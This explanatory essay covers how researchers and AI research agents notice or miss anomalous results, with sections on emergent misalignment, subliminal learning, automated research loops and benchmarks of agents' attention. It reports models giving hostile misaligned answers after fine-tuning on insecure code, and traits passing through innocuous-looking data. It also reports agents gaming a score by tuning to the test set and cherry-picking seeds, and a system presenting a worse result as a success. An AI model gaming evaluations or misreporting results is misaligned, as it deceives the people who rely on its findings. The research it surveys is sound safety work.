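Much of this dispute is about the word "hypothesis". Both sides agree with Kuhn that people need expectations to recognise a surprise. The experiment supports the narrower claim that many students didn't draw a graph when they had questions they could answer without one. In terms of the five steps, they failed to record the anomaly because they had no graph to look at.

*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews a 2013 experiment in which Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The last set of scans contained an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary)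 Invisible Gorilla*, they had scrolled past it more than four times on average, and all the radiologists saw it when the experimenters showed them the image again.

All 25 people without medical training missed the gorilla too. The Association for Psychological Science concludes that experts are somewhat less prone to this kind of blindness, but Hults and colleagues think too few people saw the gorilla to tell.

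Radiologists also miss things that matter to patients. In another experiment that Hults and colleagues review, 33 of 50 radiologists who were searching for lung nodules failed to report a large breast mass. Instructions make a big difference. In a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions, specialists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who knew which kind of lesion to look for found at least one in 55.5 of the 60 patients on average. Hults and colleagues suggest having a second person, with different expectations or a different task, review the same images. (They also warn that many of the medical studies can't separate inattention from other reasons for missing something.)

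### Anomalies that left no record

We can't judge from the published record how good researchers are at noticing anomalies, because the ones nobody notices usually go unrecorded. Grokking and double descent are famous because somebody eventually took an interest in them. The record would contain the same kind of success stories whether researchers missed one in ten such effects or nine in ten.

Occasionally the evidence survives and someone can go back to it. *Serendipity in oto-rhino-laryngology* mentions that before Paul Dirac's theory proposed the positron, the positively charged counterpart of the electron, physicists had overlooked its clearly visible tracks. They had no reason to treat the tracks as important.

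More often, researchers who miss an odd result have no record to go back to. *The Prepared Mind*, an essay about automated laboratories, retells how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered in 1958 what cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to. For about a month they showed cats spots of light and got no response. Then a cell fired rapidly as Hubel inserted a glass slide into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint shadow of the slide's edge, and it fired less when they rotated the slide. They later wrote that they would have been unlucky if they had quit a few hours earlier, and nobody knows how many other researchers did quit too early.

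It would be unfair to compare the share of planted anomalies that an AI agent misses with a list of human discoveries, because the list leaves out everything people missed. A fair comparison gives people and agents the same planted anomalies, and researchers have given versions of the gorilla test to language models.

### Checking an odd machine learning result

Once researchers have noticed something odd, they have to find out whether it is an artefact. In machine learning this is often cheap, because they can rerun the whole experiment with one thing changed. Each change tests for a different kind of mistake:

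| Check | What changes | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed | The starting weights and the order of the examples | A fluke of one run |
| Independent code | The program, preferably written by someone else | A bug in training or scoring |
| Altered data | The examples, or the part under suspicion | Leaked answers or a quirk of one dataset |
| Another model | The network's design, size or maker | A quirk of one model |

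A program generates its random choices from a number called a random seed, so runs with the same seed and settings should give much the same result. The teams behind grokking and the outlier features both ran checks of this kind.

One check is rarely enough, because most odd results are errors. As an illustration, suppose that only 3 of 100 odd results are real, and that each check passes 90% of real effects and 20% of errors. The first check passes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 real effects and 0.2 × 97 = 19.4 errors, so about 12% of the survivors are real. Further checks give:

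| Checks passed | Real effects left | Errors left | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 97 | 3% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 39% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 74% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 93% |

Each check multiplies the odds that a surviving result is real by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. Later checks take much less work than the first because only about 22 results need a second check and about six need a third. But the checks also reject about a third of the real discoveries by the fourth round.

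The share of results that are real after a check depends heavily on the share that were real before it. If 30 of the 100 results were real, instead of 3, a single check would raise the share to 66%. With only 3 real results, 22% of the 100 pass the first check, but the biologists' surprises recurred in 55% of follow-ups. Their surprises may have been real more often than 3 times in 100, or their follow-ups may have been easier to pass.

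The calculation also assumes that the checks fail independently. Suppose the errors that survive the first check all come from a bug in the scoring program, and the second check only changes the seed. All 19.4 errors pass again because the bug is still there, and the share of real results falls slightly, to 11%. Trying ten new seeds wouldn't help either. For the same reason, it's worth having someone else write a second scoring program instead of rerunning the first.

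### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in early 2025. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The model then produced misaligned answers on subjects unrelated to code, such as claims that AI should enslave humans or dangerous advice for someone who was bored. On questions the team had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original model's.

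Researchers were studying whether models can describe habits they picked up in training. They trained a model to write insecure code, asked it about itself, and got worrying answers that the coding habit didn't explain. If they had measured only how insecure the code was, they would have had no reason to ask about anything else.

The most informative checks involved changing the training data. A model that the team trained on secure code didn't show the behaviour, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough to cause it. The team then kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. That model also behaved normally, so the insecure code wasn't enough by itself either, and the apparent motive for supplying it seemed to matter.

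They also compared the model with one trained to comply with harmful requests. The second model accepted such requests far more often but was much less likely to express hostile views unprompted, so emergent misalignment wasn't simply a loss of safeguards. They found emergent misalignment in other models too, though less consistently.

Before publishing, they gave other researchers a list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. This is an unusually good way to document an anomaly, because once people have heard a result, they can easily believe they would have predicted it.

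*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* reports that a later replication found the effect with the insecure code but not with "evil numbers", a second dataset from the original work made up of numbers with sinister associations.

### Subliminal learning

Some of the same researchers soon reported an even stranger result in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026). They had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. Misalignment could spread in the same way through data that looked harmless.

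In the version of the experiment that Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a teacher model is told that it loves a certain animal and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, which addresses the obvious suspicion that the teacher wrote about the animal. The student model is trained on the remaining answers and never sees the teacher's instructions, yet it may answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

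A second suspicion is that the numbers contain a code that any model could read. Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student had started from the same base model, which suggests that the signal depends on the details of that model. A real effect can therefore fail the "another model" check, and someone who had tried only mismatched pairs of models would have dismissed this one.

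Nief and colleagues asked whether the effect came from the method of fine-tuning. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap method that leaves the model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, the new matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

where B and A are two thin matrices, α sets the size of the addition, and r is the rank, meaning the number of columns in B and rows in A. A matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million weights. At rank 8, LoRA trains only 8 × (4,000 + 4,000) = 64,000 numbers in their place. Full fine-tuning changes all 16 million.

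They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, on 10,000 teacher answers at a time, usually with six random seeds for generating the data. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the model's input, which for this model begins "You are Qwen". These are the shares of answers that mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher:

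| LoRA rank | Tested with the training prompt | Tested with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 64 | 46.3% | 12.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The untrained model mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time. When the researchers switched off the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect disappeared for the animals they tested this way. They concluded that subliminal learning is a "fragile artifact" of LoRA settings and context. In the replication of emergent misalignment, the effect was also strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, so it could be a similar artifact.

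Nief and colleagues also showed that the effect was more widespread than the first experiments with this model suggested. For instance, the effect had seemed very weak for eagles because the earlier team used rank 8, but it peaked at rank 64. For dolphins, there was no effect at any rank. Results vary so much between animals that a researcher who reports only the successful ones can easily exaggerate the effect. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* offers a statistical tool to guard against this selection.

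Experiments from July 2026 contradict the claim that only LoRA at intermediate ranks produces the effect. They used the same model and reproduced the peak at intermediate ranks when every rank had the same learning rate, which sets the step size of each training update. But low ranks need larger steps. With the best learning rate for each rank, the low ranks picked up the teacher's preference from 10,000 examples. The highest rank and full fine-tuning didn't, because they needed more data. With 250,000 examples, the effect appeared at every LoRA rank from 2 to 256, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as the data grew towards a million examples. A language model checked that the students still wrote coherent text, to rule out the possibility that they mentioned owls and cats only because training had damaged them.

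Training on the same numbers more times didn't make up for having too few examples. Students trained on 10,000 examples for 40 passes did worse than students trained on 25,800 different examples for two. Stopping one of the full fine-tuning runs early would also have been misleading. For about a thousand steps the student almost never named a cat, and then it suddenly began to. The probability it gave to the word "cat" had been rising smoothly all along, but the sampling method never picks very unlikely words.

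The July experiments answer the objection about rank but not the one about context, since they didn't vary the system prompt. No one has a full explanation yet, although research agents have also worked on subliminal learning. When the July experiments used selected pairs of better and worse answers instead of numbers to pass on a preference, it transferred more strongly at higher ranks than at lower ones. This was the reverse of the pattern with numbers, and the experimenters couldn't explain why.

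## Where an automated research loop can lose a surprise

A research agent works only from the text its scaffold gives it. The scaffold often also sets how long an experiment runs, which numbers the agent gets back and what happens to the code afterwards. The agent can therefore miss an odd result that would be obvious in the full data.

### The keep-or-revert loop

The best-known loop of this kind comes from Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, set up a coding agent to improve a small language model overnight. The agent may edit one file, which contains the model and its training procedure, but not the file that contains the data and the scoring. The loop is:

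1. Read the current code and the log of earlier experiments.
2. Propose a change and edit the file.
3. Train for five minutes.
4. Read the metric.
5. Keep the edit if the metric improved, and otherwise restore the previous code.
6. Add the result to the log.
7. Go back to step 1.

The metric is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of held-out text, so lower is better. If c is the current code, c′ the edited code and m the metric, each pass applies the rule

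c ← c′ if m(c′) < m(c); otherwise c stays the same

Karpathy gave every run the same training time so that results would be comparable whatever the agent changed. The agent could do about 12 runs an hour, or about 100 overnight. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports a two-day session of 700 experiments in which the agent found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster. The log contained little more than a line for each of the other 680 or so experiments.

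In a version of *autoresearch* adapted for Apple computers, such a line contains only an identifier for the code, the metric, memory use, training speed, the word "keep", "discard" or "crash", and a short description. Everything the training program prints goes to a separate file. The instructions tell the agent not to let that output "flood your context" (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once) and to look at the end of the file if the run crashes. This saves a lot of reading, but an agent that follows the instructions won't see a strange loss curve that ends in an ordinary score.

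Kahn reports that some critics saw nothing new in Karpathy's agent, because companies have long used automated searches to tune models. Karpathy replied that his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. It could also identify anomalies in a training log, which a random search can't do, but little in the loop prompts it to.

### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, built by the company Sakana AI with university researchers, aims to produce a finished paper rather than lower a metric. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* describes two versions. In the first, people supply working code for a topic. The system proposes ideas, drops any that are too close to published work, and plans up to five experiments, each limited to two hours, on one of the remaining ideas. It takes notes after each experiment and uses them to plan the next, then writes and reviews the paper.

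The second version writes its own code and explores many variants in parallel. It builds a prototype, tunes it, runs the main experiments, and then removes components to see which matter. Each experiment may run for an hour. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising variant and the system abandons the others.

This pipeline keeps much more information than autoresearch. It saves losses and other measurements, plots them, and passes the plots to a model that can read images. It also repeats experiments with new random seeds. But the image-reading model checks for faults such as missing legends and misleading plots, and the system labels any experiment with such a fault "buggy". A real but bizarre result might get the same label. The tuning stage also ends once the training curves level off and the code has run on two datasets, which would be too early to see grokking.

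People decide in advance what the supplied code measures. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* includes a grokking template that returns the losses and the number of steps to perfect accuracy on held-out examples. The step count helps find ways to speed up grokking, but only someone who already knew about grokking would think to record it.

A result can reach the final paper and still be misinterpreted there. *The AI Scientist* (2024), which describes an early version of the system, quotes a generated paper that reported a "3.3% improvement (from 0.090 to 0.093)" on a measure where lower is better. The researchers found that the generated paper's main numbers matched the experimental logs, so the system had recorded the disappointing result correctly but described it as a success.

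### Five ways to lose a result

A surprise can disappear at several points in these loops:

| What happens | What remains | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The run ends before the effect appears | An ordinary-looking curve | Record |
| The program never logs the relevant quantity | Nothing | Record |
| The agent reads back only the metric | A file that nobody opens | Register |
| The loop reverts the change | A line in the log | Pursue |
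| The agent's memory leaves the result out | A result that later proposals ignore | Pursue |

An automated research loop that tried ways of compressing language models and logged only perplexity would not record the outlier features that made some of those methods fail.

*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes a loop with two further risks. First, a separate evaluator watches each run and can stop it early, which saves computing time on hopeless changes but also cuts off anything that would have happened later. Second, the agent's prompt includes only the last K experiments. If K were 20 and each run took five minutes, an odd result would drop out of the prompt after 100 minutes, and the agent couldn't connect it with another one hours later.

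### A grokking run in the loop

Suppose an agent has to raise test accuracy on division modulo 97, and each run lasts 10,000 steps. As in the OpenAI experiment, the network fits its training data by about step 1,000, but its test accuracy won't start to climb until about step 100,000. Until then it gets about 1 in 97 test equations right by chance. The log might look like this:

| Change | Test accuracy | Status |
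|---|---|---|
| None (first run) | 1.03% | keep |
| Double the learning rate | 0.97% | discard |
| Increase weight decay | 1.01% | discard |
| Make the layers narrower | 1.10% | keep |

There are 4,656 test equations, so luck alone typically moves the score by about 0.15 percentage points. These differences are just noise, but the loop still keeps the narrower layers. Suppose the extra weight decay would have made the jump happen at step 30,000 instead of step 100,000. It would then be the most important change in the table, but the loop reverts it because at step 10,000 it looks the same as a useless change.

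Adding training accuracy to the log wouldn't help much, because it would be 100% in every row, which looks like ordinary overfitting. The agent would need longer runs. If 10,000 steps take five minutes, 100,000 take 50 minutes, and the million steps of the OpenAI run take more than eight hours. That one experiment would take up a night in which the agent could have run 100 shorter ones. Under the adapted instructions for autoresearch, the agent must also kill any run that passes ten minutes and treat it as a failure, which rules out the kind of accident that revealed grokking.

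If the metric were test loss, the loop would make the discovery less likely. In the OpenAI run, test loss began to rise at about step 100. An edit that stopped training there would improve the score, so the loop would keep it, and every later experiment would be 100 times shorter.

The loop would work well in one case, where a change moved the jump to before step 10,000. Test accuracy would then be nearly 100% instead of 1%, so the loop would keep the change at once. As with Goodyear's rubber, the surprise would show up in the score. The agent still wouldn't need to find out why the network had previously taken so long.

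### Ten weeks with one agent

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) contains an unusually full record of a keep-or-revert loop. A single language model worked on designing an image classifier, testing about 100 changes one at a time over ten weeks and using about 2,400 GPU hours. It could also consult training curves, and several times it saw that a curve had diverged and rejected the run even though the final score looked acceptable.

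The researchers deliberately chose an unfamiliar problem. An image network turns a picture into many filtered versions of it, called channels. A standard vision transformer uses attention to compare different places in the picture, but the agent's transformer had to compare channels instead, so the agent couldn't just copy well-known designs.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. The first change the loop accepted added a standard transformer component, the feedforward sublayer, to each attention block, and that alone supplied 79.5% of the gain. Progress then slowed sharply over the first 42 changes:

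| Changes | Accepted | Average gain when accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 of 6 | 5.71 points |
| 7–13 | 5 of 7 | 0.32 points |
| 14–42 | 6 of 29 | 0.17 points |

The smallest accepted gain was 0.01 points, which is one image in 10,000. The team didn't repeat every accepted change with new random seeds, so some of these gains are probably luck.

In the next phase, on CIFAR-100, the record lists one change as both discarded and 2.77 points better than the best model so far. The changed model scored 84.11%, while the model that eventually won the phase scored 83.37%. The discarded model may have trained for longer, in which case the scores aren't comparable.

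The agent also wrote that it was stuck but kept proposing similar changes. In the final phase, on ImageNet, it gained 0.26 points by simplifying the attention calculation in the deepest part of the network. Its next five proposals were small variations on that change, and all five failed. It repeatedly wrote that it should try something else, in one case "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", and then proposed another variation on the next turn. The sixth proposal used a different kind of operation and also failed.

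The agent tried multiple attention heads at two different points in the project and lost 1.13 points the first time and 0.36 the second, although more heads are generally better in ordinary image transformers. The loop reverted both changes, but the log also recorded failures, so the finding was not lost. The agent suggested that splitting the picture among heads leaves each one with too little information to compare channels. Safdar and Saadeldin consider this a rediscovery because, by their account, a 2021 network called XCiT uses a single head for the same reason.

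A reverted change can also become worth trying again when the network and dataset change. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, made the CIFAR-10 model worse by 0.68 points but later improved the larger model on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset by 0.77. The agent didn't recheck settings it had logged as "discard" until the researchers told it to retune for the new scale.

The agent's log eventually grew too long for the model to use effectively, so the researchers had the agent write a summary of the "empirical laws" it had found and read it alongside the log. They say this made later proposals more coherent. The summary could also make exceptions easier to overlook, since a list of laws tends to leave out results that don't fit.

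### Was the loop to blame?

Safdar and Saadeldin argue that the workflow caused most of the agent's caution. A loop that accepts only immediate improvements can't return to an earlier design or combine changes that work only together. If each of two changes lowers the score by 0.2 points alone, but together they would raise it by a full point, the loop rejects the first before trying the second with it.

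The researchers' main evidence comes from changing the agent's conditions but not the model. Only two of the first 42 proposals changed the code, and the rest changed settings. The researchers then gave the agent access to published papers, authorised code changes, and told it to cite a paper or declare that it was extrapolating. Of the next 21 proposals, 16 changed the code. This shift shows that instructions matter a great deal, but not how much of the agent's earlier caution came from the keep-or-revert rule.

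The researchers attribute part of the problem to the model itself. After a bold idea failed, the agent went back to small changes for several turns, even though the workflow allowed another bold one. They studied one run of one agent on one problem, with no human or alternative loop for comparison, and they offer their attribution as a hypothesis. Another run with the same agent might have gone quite differently.

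*Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes similar narrowing in loops built on autoresearch, where the variety of edits collapses. For about the first 60 iterations, the agent tries changes to the optimizer, the network's design, the data and the regularisation. Later it concentrates on fewer kinds of change, which leaves fewer chances of stumbling on an unexpected effect.

### Nine agents and one score

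Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents at Anthropic more freedom. The agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

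Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. The agents shared findings and code, and could submit any number of answers for scoring.

The agents' advantage over people is smaller than it looks, partly because unlimited scoring let them tune their methods to the test set. Some also tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. The researchers tried two ideas on new datasets, and both worked on mathematics, but only one worked on code. One of the agents' best ideas raised a production model's score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

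The researchers also found in early trials that agents following a fixed sequence of planning, coding, testing and analysis did worse than agents with no prescribed workflow. Agents without a set workflow could run a small experiment to check a doubtful assumption before committing to a full one. When nobody assigned them different directions, however, they soon settled on the same few, such as having a model train on its own answers.

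Wen and colleagues also criticise searches that evaluate ideas by score alone, because these ignore loss curves, gradient norms (the overall size of the slopes that drive each update) and the model's predictions. If a good idea fails because the gradients explode, a search that uses only the score may abandon the whole approach, whereas an agent that reads the log can fix the settings and try again. The argument is plausible, but the team base it on informal development runs.

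They think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to "designing evals" (the evaluations on which agents try to improve their scores). The agents found shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics dataset, for example, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, which let it score well without learning from the weak model. The agent used this regularity because it raised the score, and would have had no use for one that didn't affect the score.

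### Recording more than the score

A loop can record more than this. Ziming Liu, who led the Omnigrok study, built one that tracks more than 100 quantities during grokking, including changes in the network's weights, gradients and internal representations. In Liu's *Discovering 108 tricks to accelerate grokking*, an agent picks out the most relevant measurements, proposes a cause, changes the training procedure accordingly and tests the result. The loop found 108 ways to make grokking start sooner.

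A search over so many quantities needs that last test. If 100 quantities unrelated to grokking each had a 5% chance of seeming related, about five would look promising by chance. Changing the training procedure can expose these coincidences. Liu doesn't report how much each trick helps, or how many of the 108 are variations on the same idea.

The loop also had a large advantage over the team that found grokking. Liu already knew the jump would come, so the runs could last long enough to reach it and the agent had a definite event to explain. Logging 100 quantities avoids the problem of reading only one number, but it wouldn't have revealed grokking in a run that ended at step 10,000. Some of the measurements might still have shown that the network was changing.

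*Athanor* (2026) describes another agent that looked at more than its score while a run was still in progress. The agent was training a language model and had set a program to wake it when a chosen event appeared in the training log. When woken, it compared the model's answers at step 25 with those from before training. It wrote a test for answers stuck in repetition, which measured how much their last 6,000 characters shrank under compression, since repeated text compresses very well.

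The model got stuck when it always chose the most likely next token, but not when it chose tokens with some randomness. Its training used only the random method, while five of the six test tasks used the most likely token, and 25 steps of training had not fixed the problem. The agent rewrote the training code so that some practice answers also used the most likely token, then continued with the new version. It had noticed an odd result, looked for the cause and acted on it, all to reach the goal it already had.

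## Tests of whether AI agents register odd results

The agent in *Athanor* noticed that its model was stuck in repetition, but we can't infer from one success how often agents miss odd results. To find out, researchers have given language models Yanai and Lercher's gorilla data, plots of altered data, and false results in the middle of long investigations. Others have searched the traces of ordinary runs for evidence the agents had collected but never used.

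### Altered plots

*Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025) reports that neither ChatGPT 4o nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned anything strange when given the gorilla data in February 2025. Both received only the open question, the version with which most students had found the gorilla. ChatGPT plotted steps against body mass index and wrote that the plot showed no strong correlation. Claude calculated the correlations, −0.31 for men and −0.23 for women, and wrote code for a dashboard that included the same plot.

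When the experimenter uploaded the plot as an image and asked about it, ChatGPT wrote that the points formed an "artistic pattern", while Claude concluded that someone had generated or heavily processed the data. Neither recognised the gorilla in the plot, but Claude's conclusion is the one an analyst would need.

So the models could notice something odd in a picture they were shown. Claude may never have seen its own plot, because dashboard code draws its charts on the user's screen. Models without a picture tend to fall back on summary statistics, such as means and correlations, which won't reveal a gorilla in the data. In *Does visualization help AI understand data?* (2025), Claude used terms such as "mean" and "range" up to ten times as often when it got only the data as when it got only a plot. The gorilla test was an informal trial of two models that are now old, though, so it can't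 be used to estimate how often models notice such anomalies.

Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, ran a more systematic test called bluffbench. They work at Posit, a company that makes data-analysis software, and they secretly altered well-known datasets before asking models to plot them. In a dataset about cars, for example, they replaced each car's horsepower h with

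h′ = max(h) − h

One test reversed the horsepower values in a dataset of cars, so that cars of 100, 200 and 300 horsepower would become cars of 200, 100 and 0. Fuel efficiency falls as horsepower rises in the real data, so it rose in the altered plot. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all plotted the altered data and then described fuel efficiency as falling.

There were 11 such datasets, and each model tried each one three times. The models got about a tenth of them right at best. They got 50 to 65% right on 13 invented datasets whose labels only suggested a trend, such as exam scores against hours of study, and 67 to 85% right when the labels were meaningless. The models could therefore read most plots, but went wrong when they had a strong expectation, like the people who briefly saw a black four of hearts and reported a normal card.

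Couch and Altman tried to improve Claude Opus 4.5's score on the altered datasets by giving it more time to think, letting it write private notes, and having a second model describe the plot in words, but none of these raised the score above about 10%. When they started the model's answer with the correct description, the model went on to contradict it. In January 2026, Altman and Couch still reported in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* that the models they tested had largely failed.

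Then the scores rose quickly. Couch and Altman (2026), in *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots*, list the models that set a new record on the altered datasets:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B | March 2026 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
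| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

Claude Fable 5's 73% score on bluffbench understates its ability to notice odd results, because in most of the cases it failed, a safety filter had mistaken the task for biology and passed it to an older model. But newer models' training data may include descriptions of bluffbench, and the test is unrealistically simple, since the model makes one plot and immediately has to interpret it.

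Posit (2026) made a harder version, bluffbench2, which resembles an ordinary working session. The agent first makes a few unrelated plots and tables, and automatic reminders clutter the conversation. The user then asks for another plot, which contains a realistic fault, such as readings from a stuck sensor, swapped columns or mixed units. The agent gets a full point for mentioning the fault unprompted and half a point for mentioning it only when the user asks what it sees. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%.

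Two results suggest that the models mostly failed to see the faults, rather than seeing them and saying nothing. First, a model that saw every fault but kept quiet until asked would score 50%. The model that scored 16% mentioned the fault in at most 32% of cases, even if all its points were half points. Second, Posit found that models reliably pointed out slightly more obvious versions of the same faults. Posit gives no human scores, and says that only an attentive analyst would do well.

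The agents also sometimes drew fitted trend lines over the data without being asked, which made some faults harder to see. When they did, they were much less likely to notice the fault.

The newest models still make many mistakes with scientific images. On Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* test (November 2026), the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 of 161 tasks (64%) correctly on all three attempts. Each task asks a specific question about an image, so the model knows roughly what to look for, unlike an agent that has to notice a fault by itself.

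### False results in a long investigation

A plot shows the whole anomaly at once, but a research result often looks odd only when compared with other results, which an agent may have read many steps earlier. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tested this by turning 30 neuroscience papers into a kind of game. The agent proposes a question, designs a study and reads the result, all in words. A program matches each proposal to the nearest question or study in the paper and gives hints when nothing is close enough. The results come from the paper, so nobody runs an experiment.

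Some results are false. At setting a, which the experimenter chooses, the program replaces a true result with a plausible false one with probability

P(false) = a / 10

At setting 3, for example, about 30% of the results contradict the paper. After each result, the agent must repeat the study, explore a new question or draw a conclusion. Cui counted a false result as caught only if the agent immediately chose to repeat the study. The models were o3, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released in 2025.

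As a control, Cui showed the models the false results by themselves and asked whether each was scientifically valid. Many models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Inside the long task, they sometimes caught an even smaller share of the false results. Agents repeated more studies as the rate of false results rose, but they seldom repeated a study whose result was true. Cui attributes the misses to "cognitive tunneling," in which keeping its story coherent and making progress leaves an agent with less attention for doubting the latest result.

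Repeating the study is a questionable measure of whether an agent noticed something, although repeats are easy to count and the instructions explicitly offer them for results that "appear unreliable". The measure misses an agent that doubts a result but tests it with a different study, or that writes down its doubt and gives the result less weight in its conclusion. A different study could even be the better check, as with the second scoring program that exposes a bug a rerun would miss. The false results are also plausible, so a neuroscientist who hadn't read the paper might accept many of them too, but Cui didn't test any people. An agent that remembered the paper could catch a false result without any scientific judgement.

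The comparison with guessing is also misleading. It costs nothing to answer "invalid" when someone asks about a statement, but repeating a study uses up a turn, so a sensible agent needs more evidence before it does so. Suppose 10 of 100 results are false. One agent tosses a coin after each result, and another rarely repeats a study but has some judgement:

| Agent | False results repeated | True results repeated | Share of repeats that were justified |
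|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 5 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 10% |
| Rarely repeats | 3 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 60% |

The second agent catches fewer false results but is far better at telling them from true ones. Cui's agents resembled it, since they repeated far fewer studies with true results than with false ones. This suggests they could tell the two apart to some extent, and missed false results partly because they were reluctant to act on their doubts. The experiment shows that these agents let many false results through, and a false result accepted early can distort all of an agent's later work. However, it doesn't clearly show that long tasks make agents worse at noticing anomalies.

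### Evidence that agents collected and ignored

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas of science and examined how the agents treated evidence they had gathered themselves. The researchers did not plant any odd results. Some tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation, while others required working out something hidden, such as which metals a solution contains. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

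In a sample of traces, they found that agents ignored evidence in 68%, never updated a belief in 71%, and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, also produced the labels behind these figures, in two passes, and the percentages come from the patterns those labels form:

1. The model reads the trace in overlapping stretches of 20 messages and labels each step as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a judgement.
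2. It draws arrows between the steps, for instance from a piece of evidence to the judgement it informed or the hypothesis it contradicted.
3. The researchers search the finished diagram for set patterns. Evidence with no arrow to any later step counts as ignored, and a trace in which no hypothesis ever changes into another counts as one without updating.

Three experts checked the labels on 25 traces. They agreed with the model 95.7% of the time and with one another 92.6% of the time. This supports the labels and arrows the model drew, but the figure for ignored evidence depends on arrows it didn't draw. Its instructions were to leave an arrow out when uncertain, so some evidence may count as "ignored" only because the model was unsure.

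The labeller also had to count every tool output as evidence, however trivial. This may be why the rate of ignored evidence was highest, at 82%, in tasks that mostly involved following a procedure, and lowest, at 60%, in those that required testing hypotheses. The figures for each model point to a related problem:

| Pattern found in the trace | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
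| Ignored some evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Never updated a belief | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revised a belief after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |

Claude was the best of the three at the tasks and revised its beliefs most often, but it also ignored evidence in the most traces. It made more tool calls than the others, which gave it more chances to leave a result unused. If each result had a 10% chance of going unused, 34% of traces with four results would contain an unused one, compared with 79% of traces with fifteen. The 68% figure is therefore a poor guide to how carefully an agent reasons. The figures on updating are more informative but not exact, since the study's appendix elsewhere gives 4%, not 41%, as the share of traces in which Claude revised a belief after a refutation.

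Individual traces are easier to judge. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. In the type of spectrum that mattered here, each signal comes from a group of hydrogen atoms, and its size shows how many there are. The agent suspected an isopropyl ester, a molecule with a branch that carries two identical groups of three hydrogens. It simulated the spectrum of its candidate and compared it with the measured one:

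| | Position of the signal | Hydrogens |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated for the candidate | 1.46 | 6 |
| Measured | 1.43 | 3 |

The agent read this correctly and wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." Two messages later, without checking the anomaly, it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, explaining that simulations are approximations and can have errors. Such errors could account for the small difference in position, but not for three missing hydrogens, because any isopropyl group has six in that place.

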